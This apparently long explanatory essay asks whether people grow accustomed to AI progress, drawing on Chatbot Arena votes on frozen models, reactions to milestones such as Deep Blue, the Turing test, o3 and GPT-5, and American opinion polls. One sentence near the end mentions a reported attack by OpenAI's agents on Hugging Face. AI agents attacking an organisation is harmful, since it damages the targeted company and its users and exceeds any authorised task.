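Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the public log of votes from May 2023 to mid-August 2024. They kept only votes between two frozen models, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. Some of the frozen models were dated versions that a company promises not to change, such as the March and June versions of GPT-4, which count as two models. The rest had published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could keep running the same copy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that might have referred to different models at different times.

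Suppose that the same two frozen models meet in January and again in June, and people reject both answers more often in June. The models are the same, and voters can't be reacting to a brand name. The cause must be the voters themselves, the questions they ask, or the way the site runs the models and displays their answers. To measure such changes, Chen, Zheng and Zhu fitted this equation:

chance of rejecting both = (usual rate for this pair) + *β* × (months since May 2023)

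Each pair has its own usual rate, so *β* reflects only changes in the verdicts on the same pair, no matter how many better or worse models join the site.

They describe a single vote with a threshold. A voter sees two answers whose quality seems to her to be *q*₁ and *q*₂, and she has a standard *r* that an answer must reach. She rejects both when

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*.

If a voter thinks two answers are worth 6 and 7 and her standard is 5, she votes for the second. If her standard rises to 8, she rejects both, even though she still thinks the second is better. She would also reject both if her standard were 6.5 and, after reading more carefully, she found a mistake in each and lowered their scores to 5 and 6. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call her pickier in either case, because the votes don't show whether she raised her standard or read more closely.

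### Harsher verdicts, same ranking

For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. These pairs included some of the strongest models of 2023 as well as small open ones.

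The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the 15-month trend combines many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was only 1.10 points a month.

The last week of data is also strange. On 7 August 2024, traffic jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day, and rejections on frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points. People's standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, but an influx of different voters could have that effect. Without that week, the estimate is 1.56 points a month. A range of 1 to 1.7 points a month seems safer than the headline figure.

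Voters' opinions of which model was better changed much less. When one model had a clearly higher rating, it won about two-thirds of the votes that favoured one answer over the other. That share had no trend in 2024. The data rule out a change of more than about two points over seven and a half months, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, when few people were voting, but by December it had settled four to six points below its starting level.

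Careless voting is an unlikely explanation for the rise in rejections. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that some visitors come for free access to AI models and vote more or less at random. But random clicks on four buttons could raise rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% only if about four-fifths of all votes became random. That would also have lowered the stronger model's share from two-thirds to about 54% and made ties more common, and neither happened.

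The steady share of ties also helps distinguish a moved baseline from desensitization. Desensitized people care less about any difference, so they should have called more ties. People whose baseline has moved should reject more answers but still tell good ones from better ones, as these voters did.

### Who became harder to please

Rejections could rise without anybody changing their mind if early visitors to Arena were enthusiasts and later ones were sceptics. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared each voter's later votes with that voter's earlier ones. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, rejections on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a much smaller group who had judged exactly the same pair more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, give or take about 1.3.

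A "voter" here is an identifier based on a network address. Everyone in an office may share one address, and a person who votes at home and at work has two. Some of the 24,508 "voters" could therefore be groups of people whose makeup changed over time.

Practice on the site accounts for part of the rise. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for how many votes each person had already cast, the estimate fell from 1.90 points to 1.50. Regular voters may learn to spot mistakes, or they may get bored and press "both are bad" to move on.

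For each month later that a person arrived at Arena, their first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of models. By August 2024, first votes were 11.6 points harsher than in May 2023. Boredom with Arena can't explain this change among newcomers. Perhaps they had already used better AI elsewhere and brought a higher standard with them. If so, they resembled the young fishers in the Gulf of California, who took the conditions they started with as normal, although AI had improved while the fishery had declined. But later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people, and some were probably regular users with a new network address.

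People might also compare each answer with the last one they saw. If so, voters who had just seen a very strong model's answer should have judged the next pair more harshly. The site chose the models, so voters could not arrange this themselves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found no sign of it. When the better model in the previous battle was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a rejection fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

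The launch of a new leading model had no consistent effect either. Rejections on frozen pairs rose by 5 points when GPT-4o was released in May 2024, but they had fallen by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo took the lead a month earlier. In the formula for a moving baseline, the speed *a* must be very small for a single encounter. People seem to have adjusted over months, in line with Helson's adaptation-level theory.

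### The models improved, but rejections stayed level

Across all votes on Arena, including those on new models, people rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Voters' standards rose about as fast as the quality of the answers.

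The same thing happens in the worked example where the gap between capability and the baseline settles at a fixed size. Voters judged the same pairs of unchanged models 17.8 points more harshly in August 2024 than at the start. So if Arena had never added a better model, people would, very roughly, have been rejecting both answers 37% of the time by then.

The balance did not last. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's own data, Gostev (2026) looked only at battles between the top 25 models. People rejected both answers 17% to 20% of the time before reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, arrived. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest data. On software questions that required expert knowledge, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

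These figures are compatible with rising standards because the top 25 models kept changing. The models may have improved faster than people's standards rose, or the standards may have stopped rising. Votes on models that did not change could show which happened, but no published analysis of such votes seems to extend beyond August 2024. Gostev doubts that the models got worse, so he thinks the occasional increases in his charts came from people expecting more and asking for different things.

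### Other reasons for the rise

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated their analysis in many ways to see whether something other than the voters had changed.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise in rejections, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, maths and seven signs of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Altered serving | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
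| Altered serving | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Look only within periods between the 11 largest edits to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Changes to the website | Look only within periods between any of 56 edits | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves | 1.90 |

Harder prompts are the most serious alternative explanation. LMSYS had an AI model tag every prompt for signs of difficulty, but such tags are unreliable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that Llama 3 70B, which the site had been using to sort prompts into categories, caught only 49% of the prompts that a panel of four other models labelled hard. If Llama 3 70B also tagged the prompts from the earlier votes, the adjustment for difficulty was too small.

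Still, adjusting for the tags, prompt length and whether there was a follow-up lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Even if perfect information had lowered it by four times as much, about 1.15 points a month would remain. People may also have learned which questions chatbots get wrong and enjoyed asking them. Such questions can look easy to whoever is tagging them, and the public log contains no prompts or answers to check. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked separately at prompts that the log marks as common and found a rise of 1.61 points, but the margin of error included zero.

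A frozen model can also give different answers if its host changes the hidden instructions or limits the length of replies. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked passed their test for stable answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B got 5.9% longer each month although its weights were fixed, so either its host changed something or people were asking for longer answers. Rejections also rose for pairs where both models passed the test, but only 42,103 votes were on such pairs. An answer can also get worse without changing length.

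Changes to the website are a less likely cause. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points when LMSYS made a large edit to the voting page, but they moved just as much on 36 dates without such an edit. The dates of the edits come from the site's public code, and LMSYS may have deployed some edits a little later.

Even if the voters did change, the data can't establish that better AI changed them. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that changed steadily over those months would fit the data equally well, such as increasingly ambitious advertising or the fading novelty of talking to AI. The log also doesn't record what other AI systems people used.

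The study is also a preprint, and no independent team seems to have replicated it or published a detailed reply. Arena's visitors choose to compare chatbots, so they may get used to a better one faster than most people would. The rise is fairly well established among these visitors, but its size among the wider public is unknown.

### Correcting for the change with frozen references

If people become harsher towards all models at once, a company can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the change it sees in another. Suppose people reject 15% of its chatbot's answers in January and 25% in June. Over the same months, rejections on frozen pairs that don't involve the chatbot rise from 12% to 20%. The general shift then accounts for eight points of the chatbot's ten-point rise, and only the other two need an explanation specific to the chatbot.

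Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed votes on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before any correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of them. After they subtracted the monthly changes seen on other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The 17 models are therefore very unlikely to have each deteriorated for separate reasons. But harder prompts would also affect every model, so the correction works whether the voters or their prompts have changed. To separate these two causes, a site would have to save some prompts with their answers and show the same text to new voters each month.

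Leaderboard ratings cannot replace such a reference, because they depend on how models fare against one another. After noticing that models seemed to get worse, mayerwin charted their Arena ratings over time to see whether the decline was real. On its own charts, LMArena fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rates the others relative to it. If people became equally dissatisfied with every model, the gaps between the ratings would hardly change. A falling rating can show that a model is doing worse relative to others, but not whether people find its answers acceptable.

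Once nearly everyone rejects both answers in a frozen reference pair, its rejection rate can hardly rise further, so the site must add newer pairs while the old ones still work. Companies also should not always correct for higher standards. If customers now need more from a chatbot than they did two years ago, their dissatisfaction is real, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected figures together. They also warn developers who train AI on human judgements that an answer people accepted in 2023 might have failed in 2024. Mixing labels from both years could teach a model two different standards.

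### Old synthetic voices and new listeners

The closest parallel to the Arena study comes from computer-generated speech. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate some of the best systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013, on a scale from 1 to 5.

In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) played recordings from 187 sources, including some human speakers, to 304 listeners. Most of the recordings came from competitions held between 2008 and 2020. Within each competition, the systems ranked in nearly the same order as they had originally, with rank correlations of 0.89 or more. The scores shifted, typically by between a quarter and three-quarters of a point. As on Arena in 2024, people's rankings changed less than their absolute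 judgments. Some of the shift may have occurred because all the listeners were native Japanese speakers rating English speech.

These drops don't require years of getting used to better technology. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) narrowed a listening test to its better systems and found that scores fell most for those near the bottom of the new group. Listeners had apparently spread their ratings across whatever they heard, much as Parducci's theory predicts. In later experiments, Le Maguer and two co-authors similarly found that a voice's score depends on the quality of the others in the test, according to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*.

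On Arena, by contrast, a voter sees only two answers at a time, and the strength of the models in the previous battle had no detectable effect on the vote. The Arena votes are better evidence than the speech studies that people's standards rise over months, though the speech studies are good evidence that absolute scores are unstable.

A replication could start with the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025, which include the full text and the "both are bad" votes. Researchers could find identical prompts and compare the votes on them. However, the data cover only about three months, and LMArena redesigned its site in the middle of that period. To test the cause more directly, Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose giving some people stronger AI and others weaker AI for the same tasks, then asking everyone to rate the same saved answers. Participants would rate the answers again later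 to show whether any difference lasts.

### Satisfaction and alarm

The Arena study measures satisfaction with chatbots rather than alarm about AI. A user who rejects two recipes for lentil soup shows what she expects from a chatbot, but not whether she fears the technology behind it.

The votes therefore support the second of the four premises in the argument about AI, that people's baseline rises as AI improves. They don't test the third, that alarm depends on the gap between a new system and that baseline.

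## How AI milestones were received

People may raise the standard for calling a machine intelligent, just as Arena users may have raised their standard for chatbots. This tendency, called the AI effect, is much older than chatbots. Writers who think society has become numb to AI often cite it, along with recent milestones that seemed to get little reaction.

### Tesler's remark

The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea into one sentence in about 1970. In *CV*, he gives his wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and most people still quote that version. Tesler recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. “Larry” Tesler* (2013) that he and Hofstadter had been friends since their first week at Stanford.

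Hofstadter's version could simply describe a research field, since researchers work on unsolved problems. Tesler's is about how people see themselves. Tesler argued that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so when a machine or an animal can do something, they have to call it something other than intelligence. Santoro and Monin's experiment, in which reading about AI advances changed what people considered essential to being human, fits Tesler's version better.

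O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, lists more than a dozen versions of the idea that things stop being called AI once they work, beginning with a 1971 remark attributed to Bertram Raphael that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is sometimes credited with naming the AI effect and with complaining that nobody calls a thing AI once it works. The earliest attribution of that complaint to McCarthy that O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. O'Toole also gives an example that has little to do with wounded pride. Programs that factor polynomials and solve integrals began as AI research, but became so good that computer scientists moved them into the study of algorithms.

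### Chess and speech recognition

Hofstadter also predicted in his book that no chess program would beat everyone unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Davis later wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he thought the forecast had seemed far-fetched even in 1979, though hindsight might be deceiving him. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was still calling such machines science fiction in 1992.

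Hoekenga writes in *Mind over Machine* that "the world watched" Deep Blue's victory, but the meaning people gave to chess changed. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter says that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", because its play reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a board. The Wilson Quarterly reports that another scholar, Bringsjord, pointed out that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations and proposed creativity as the true test. He thought a genuinely intelligent computer could write fiction. Language models now write fiction, and people argue about whether it is good.

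In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawley (2019) suggests that many people no longer think of speech recognition as AI because their phones do it well, and that people increasingly name such systems after the task, as in "facial recognition". He offers this as an observation and cites no poll. He also notes that companies and researchers now often call fitting curves to data AI, though scientists did it for centuries without using the term. A change in what people call AI can therefore reflect marketing as well as a higher standard for intelligence.

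### Passing the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for human in a typed conversation. He predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study of nearly 500 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. Some systems had instructions to play a particular human character, called a persona. Interrogators guessing at random would pick each system as the person 50% of the time.

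| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators identified it correctly only 27% of the time, far below the 70% ceiling Turing predicted. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* claims that this "barely made the news". That is an exaggeration, or at least nobody has supported it with a count of news coverage. Shein (2025) reported the result in the trade press within days in *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, and Discover Magazine covered it for general readers in *ChatGPT4.5 Crosses the Turing Test Threshold*.

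The result was also less new than it sounded, because anyone who had followed earlier work had already heard that machines could pass for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) had reported that people judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time in an easier version of the test, in which each interrogator talked to either a person or an AI system.

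In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their written rules require two-hour interviews, so Kapor can refuse to pay if a computer passes only a five-minute chat, without changing the agreed standard.

### o3, GPT-5 and Astra

Before OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024, much of the press expected AI progress to slow. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had suggested in November that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reports that o3 set records on several hard tests, but many mainstream news sites didn't mention it for weeks. François Chollet, co-creator of the ARC-AGI tests and somewhat sceptical of bigger models, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough".

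Lovely's account of the coverage is an impression rather than a count. The timing may explain some of the silence, since OpenAI announced o3 on the Friday before Christmas. The public couldn't use the model until the following April, so readers had hardly had a chance to grow bored with it.

GPT-5 was widely anticipated before its release in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using it to having an expert with a PhD on call, and many users were disappointed. Some of their complaints were about the launch itself. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose a model for each question made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, whose manner many people liked, and soon restored it for paying customers.

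By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had covered two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so people who had used each new model had seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 launched. Most free users had not, because OpenAI had made its largest gains in reasoning models, which few of them used. Altman wrote that fewer than 1% of free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day before the launch, and that the share then rose to 7%.

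The disappointment with GPT-5 did affect David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who concluded that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. Commentators who feared fast progress worried that the release had given him and others false reassurance. This is a plausible case of lower expectations reducing alarm, although Sacks was already unsympathetic to strict AI regulation.

The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about what a high score meant. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, on which the best systems had scored almost nothing six months earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Chollet had written almost two years earlier, when o3 appeared, that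 passing an ARC-AGI test would not amount to AGI, so this standard was not introduced in response to Astra.

### What ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 had in common

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one widely repeated estimate it had 100 million users two months later. The underlying model was only a modest advance. It came from a series that OpenAI had finished training early that year, and developers had been paying to use similar models for months. ChatGPT made the technology free and as easy to use as a messaging app. Most of its users compared it with the voice assistant on their phone, so the advance seemed much larger to them than to specialists.

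The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after the o3 announcement. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had already released, and worse than o3. Yet DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors had not expected a little-known Chinese company to come so close to the American leaders, apparently at low cost, and feared that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips.

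| Release | Advance on the best earlier model | Free to try at launch | Surprise about the maker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Small | Yes | Some, as few people knew OpenAI | Sensation |
| o3 | Large | No | No | Little coverage, according to Lovely |
| R1 | None | Yes | Great | Rush of downloads and a fall in share prices |
| GPT-5 | Small compared with o3, large compared with GPT-4 | Yes | No | Heavy coverage and disappointment |

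The size of the technical advance doesn't explain these responses well. R1 didn't improve on the best available capability, while o3 improved on it a good deal. Free access probably helped ChatGPT and R1, but GPT-5 was also free and attracted attention without much awe. Surprise about who made the model seems to have mattered most for R1. We can't separate these causes with only four releases that differ in several ways, and the table includes no surprising maker whose model the public couldn't try.

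The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment". As with Sputnik, much of the worry was that the United States might lose its lead, which is a reason to develop AI faster.

### Had the baseline moved, or was the gain out of sight?

A shifted baseline fits part of the response to GPT-5. People who had used o1 and o3 compared it with those models, or with Altman's promises, and found little or no difference. A shifted baseline may also explain why some readers paid little attention to the Turing test result, because they had already heard about GPT-4's success in the easier version. It does not explain the silence about o3 well, because Chollet and others who knew the earlier models best were the most impressed.

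Lovely argues that AI's progress was easy to miss because it came in tasks most people never do. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than guessing on very hard science questions. By September 2024, o1 had overtaken human experts in the relevant fields, and three months later o3 improved on its score by about 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Meanwhile, chatbot users still encountered invented facts and a model that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely fears that policymakers and the public will ignore progress they can't see firsthand.

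If Lovely is right, experts whose work is affected should be more impressed by a new model than casual users are. Shifting baselines alone would instead make heavy users the least impressed, because they have adapted to every step. Chollet's reaction to o3 supports Lovely's claim, though it is one person's opinion. The Arena votes are evidence against a strong version of that claim. Visitors rejected fewer pairs of answers from leading models once reasoning models arrived, so some of the gain was visible to people typing ordinary questions.

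People can't have habituated to progress they never saw, and letting them watch a model do a chemist's job might alarm them immediately.

### When dropping a test is the right response

Critics of the AI effect tend to treat a revised test of intelligence as an excuse. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, notes that people deny a task requires intelligence only after a machine has done it. He thinks they can't separate intelligence from self-awareness, so when they are sure the machine isn't self-aware, they conclude that it can't be intelligent.

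People may be right to change their minds about what a milestone shows after a machine reaches it. *Reframing the "AI Effect"* argues that people once thought chess required general intelligence because they assumed a machine would have to play as humans do. Deep Blue showed that this assumption was false when it beat the world champion despite being unable to do anything but play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were learning from the result. Hofstadter also saw this possibility, writing in a line reproduced by Quotewise that each step towards AI sometimes seems to reveal only "what real intelligence is not".

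The argument can be put in terms of probability. When a machine passes a test, the odds that it has general intelligence should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of passing with general intelligence) / (chance of passing without it)

Suppose someone in 1979 gave a future chess-playing machine a 10% chance of having general intelligence before seeing it play. She thought a generally intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of beating everyone and any other machine only a 1% chance. A victory should then raise her estimate to about 91%. But once she learns that ordinary calculation is enough to win, she has to raise the 1%. If she raises it to 90%, the victory is not evidence of general intelligence and her estimate stays at 10%, so it would be a mistake for her to keep using chess as the test.

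Some evidence supported this revision. During the match, Kasparov took an illogical sacrifice by Deep Blue as a sign of human intelligence. According to Distillations magazine, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, revealed long afterwards that the move was a glitch. The programmers had installed a safeguard to keep Deep Blue playing when it couldn't work out the best move.

The Turing test looks just as poor judging by the study in which GPT-4.5 passed it. ELIZA, which follows a few simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, which was given no persona. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without teaching it anything about the world. UC San Diego quoted Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, as saying that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

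OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found flawed checks, which rejected correct solutions, in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. Prior exposure would make scores too high and flawed checks would make them too low, so Lovely's figures for software are less reliable than they seemed in January 2025.

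This defence has limits. The best reason for discounting Deep Blue's victory was that it could only play chess, and that reason does not apply to a model that passes for human, writes software and answers hard science questions. Someone who discards 20 tests one at a time, each for a sensible reason, may overlook that a single system has now passed them all. People also need evidence about how the machine succeeded or where it still fails before they discount a test, since no result could change their minds if a machine's passing were reason enough.

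*Reframing the "AI Effect"* also says that we can stop worrying about a superintelligence taking over, because progress on narrow tasks doesn't lead simply to general intelligence. That conclusion doesn't follow. Chess turned out to be a bad measure of progress towards general AI, but this doesn't tell us how much progress there has been. A system can also be dangerous without deserving to be called intelligent. Cameron Jones, who led the Turing test study, warned on the basis of its results that people should be much less confident that strangers online are human. His warning is compatible with Bergen's view of the test.

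Whether someone has revised their test for machine intelligence is a poor guide to how alarmed they are about AI. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, had said "so what?" about Deep Blue, but he told an interviewer in 2023 that the latest AI systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he found them terrifying.

Writing down a standard in advance makes it easier to tell whether a later change to it is a correction or an excuse, and companies now have a financial stake in one such standard. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Scientific American, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI, and since October 2025 an independent panel of experts has had to verify any claim that it has. The panel's members could easily disagree about what counts as "most" or "economically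 valuable" work.

### Why the cases prove so little

Lovely wrote about o3 because the coverage seemed muted, and people write about ChatGPT because it caused a sensation. Such cases can illustrate an explanation, but they can't show how often AI advances go unnoticed. Old predictions have the same weakness. People still quote Hofstadter's chess forecast because it failed memorably, and by Davis's account it was never a reliable guide to what others expected. In most cases, the people who were later unimpressed were not the ones who had made the bold predictions, so no individual's baseline may have changed.

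Scientific American suggests that people in the 1990s might have "armed the nukes" if they had been shown today's AI. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and people in the 1990s also adjusted to the web in a few years.

Newspaper coverage is a poor measure of public feeling. An editor may leave out o3 because of Christmas, because readers can't use it or because she doesn't understand the tests, even if her readers are worried about AI. Coverage of Astra is harder still to interpret because OpenAI had published a report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face eight days before the launch. A frightened reader that week might have been reacting to the attack rather than to any test score.

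A fairer study would choose its milestones by a rule that ignores how people responded. Researchers could take all 17 or so changes of leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and count the articles in the same newspapers during the two weeks after each. Dividing by the total number of articles about AI in those weeks would adjust for the general growth in coverage. Search data could show whether the public was curious, if researchers excluded the many people who search for "ChatGPT" only to open it.

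## What surveys of the public and of experts show about alarm

Polls measure alarm more directly than news coverage does, because pollsters ask people how worried they are. If people habituate to AI in the strict sense, their worry should fall with each release. If their baseline shifts, their worry should rise for a while and then level off, as the gap did in the worked example. If they worry about how capable AI is rather than how big the latest step was, their worry should keep rising, because the best systems have kept improving.

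Testing these predictions requires surveys that ask the same question repeatedly. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys and found that wording affects the results. For example, many people choose a middle answer when a poll offers one. More Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one in all five surveys, so widespread unease is well established. Trends are harder to identify because long-run comparable data on opinions about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*

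### A jump and then three flat years

The longest useful survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026.

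| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the increase in the total came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. AI has improved a great deal since then, yet the total has stayed within two points of its 2023 level. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, as Roser notes, but this hardly matters because the 2021 and 2022 results are only a point apart. A jump followed by a plateau is what we would expect if people's baseline had moved. Strict habituation fits less well, since it should have lowered the total.

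The plateau has at least three other possible causes. One is a ceiling in the survey question. People who answered "more concerned than excited" in 2023 have no stronger answer to give in 2026, so Pew's figure would stay at 52% if they became far more worried and everyone else didn't change.

A ceiling effect can hide deepening worry among the 52% of adults who were already more concerned than excited, but it can't hide worry spreading to the other 48%. If the balance of concern over excitement follows a bell curve across the population, and everyone shifts towards concern by a quarter of a standard deviation, the share who are more concerned than excited would rise from 52% to about 62%. Pew found no such rise, so a general shift of that size probably didn't happen.

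Public opinion of AI may also have settled. Someone who decided in 2023 that they disliked AI may not have thought about it since. If so, they aren't adapting to new releases, because they aren't reacting to them.

The question can also miss alarm. Respondents weigh their concern against their excitement, so a woman whose concern rises from 4 to 8 out of 10 while her excitement rises from 3 to 7 will give the same answer as before. The question is also about daily life, so someone who likes having a chatbot at work but is terrified of what AI could do in a war has no good way to say so.

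Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could in principle report how many people changed their answers. A steady total might come from people who never changed their minds or from equal numbers changing in each direction.

### Younger and older adults moved in opposite directions

Opinion changed considerably within some age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

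People moving between age groups could explain only some of this. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the survey in 2023. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%. Many young adults must therefore have become more worried themselves. Among 50-to-64-year-olds, roughly a fifth of the group had turned over, and the people who joined had been about 12 points less concerned than those who left. That accounts for only two or three points of the group's 12-point fall.

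The fall among 50-to-64-year-olds is the best sign of habituation in Pew's data, though they may also have learned that AI did them no harm. Young adults are a problem for the boiling-frog claim. If repeated contact with AI dulled alarm, they should have calmed down first, because they use it more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of June and July, 37% of adults under 30 used AI many times or almost every day, compared with 29% of those aged 50 to 64.

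Expected job losses are probably part of the explanation. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 62% to 75% in that age group in a single year.

Other Americans have also become more pessimistic about jobs. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). People can expect fewer jobs without feeling alarmed. A retired accountant may make that forecast calmly, though a student about to look for her first job is less likely to. People can also expect job losses in other industries but not in their own. YouGov, a polling company, found that fewer Americans expected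 AI to cut jobs in their own industry later in 2025 than in March, although more expected AI to have a negative effect on society.

### Worry that fell and came back

In two other series, worry fell and then rose again. In the Gallup and Bentley surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. Semafor described the latest result as a turn after two years of improving attitudes.

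YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that the share had fallen to 36% around the start of December 2024. It rose again during 2025, according to YouGov.

YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. But a steady bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, and Gallup, which recruits its panel at random, found the same dip.

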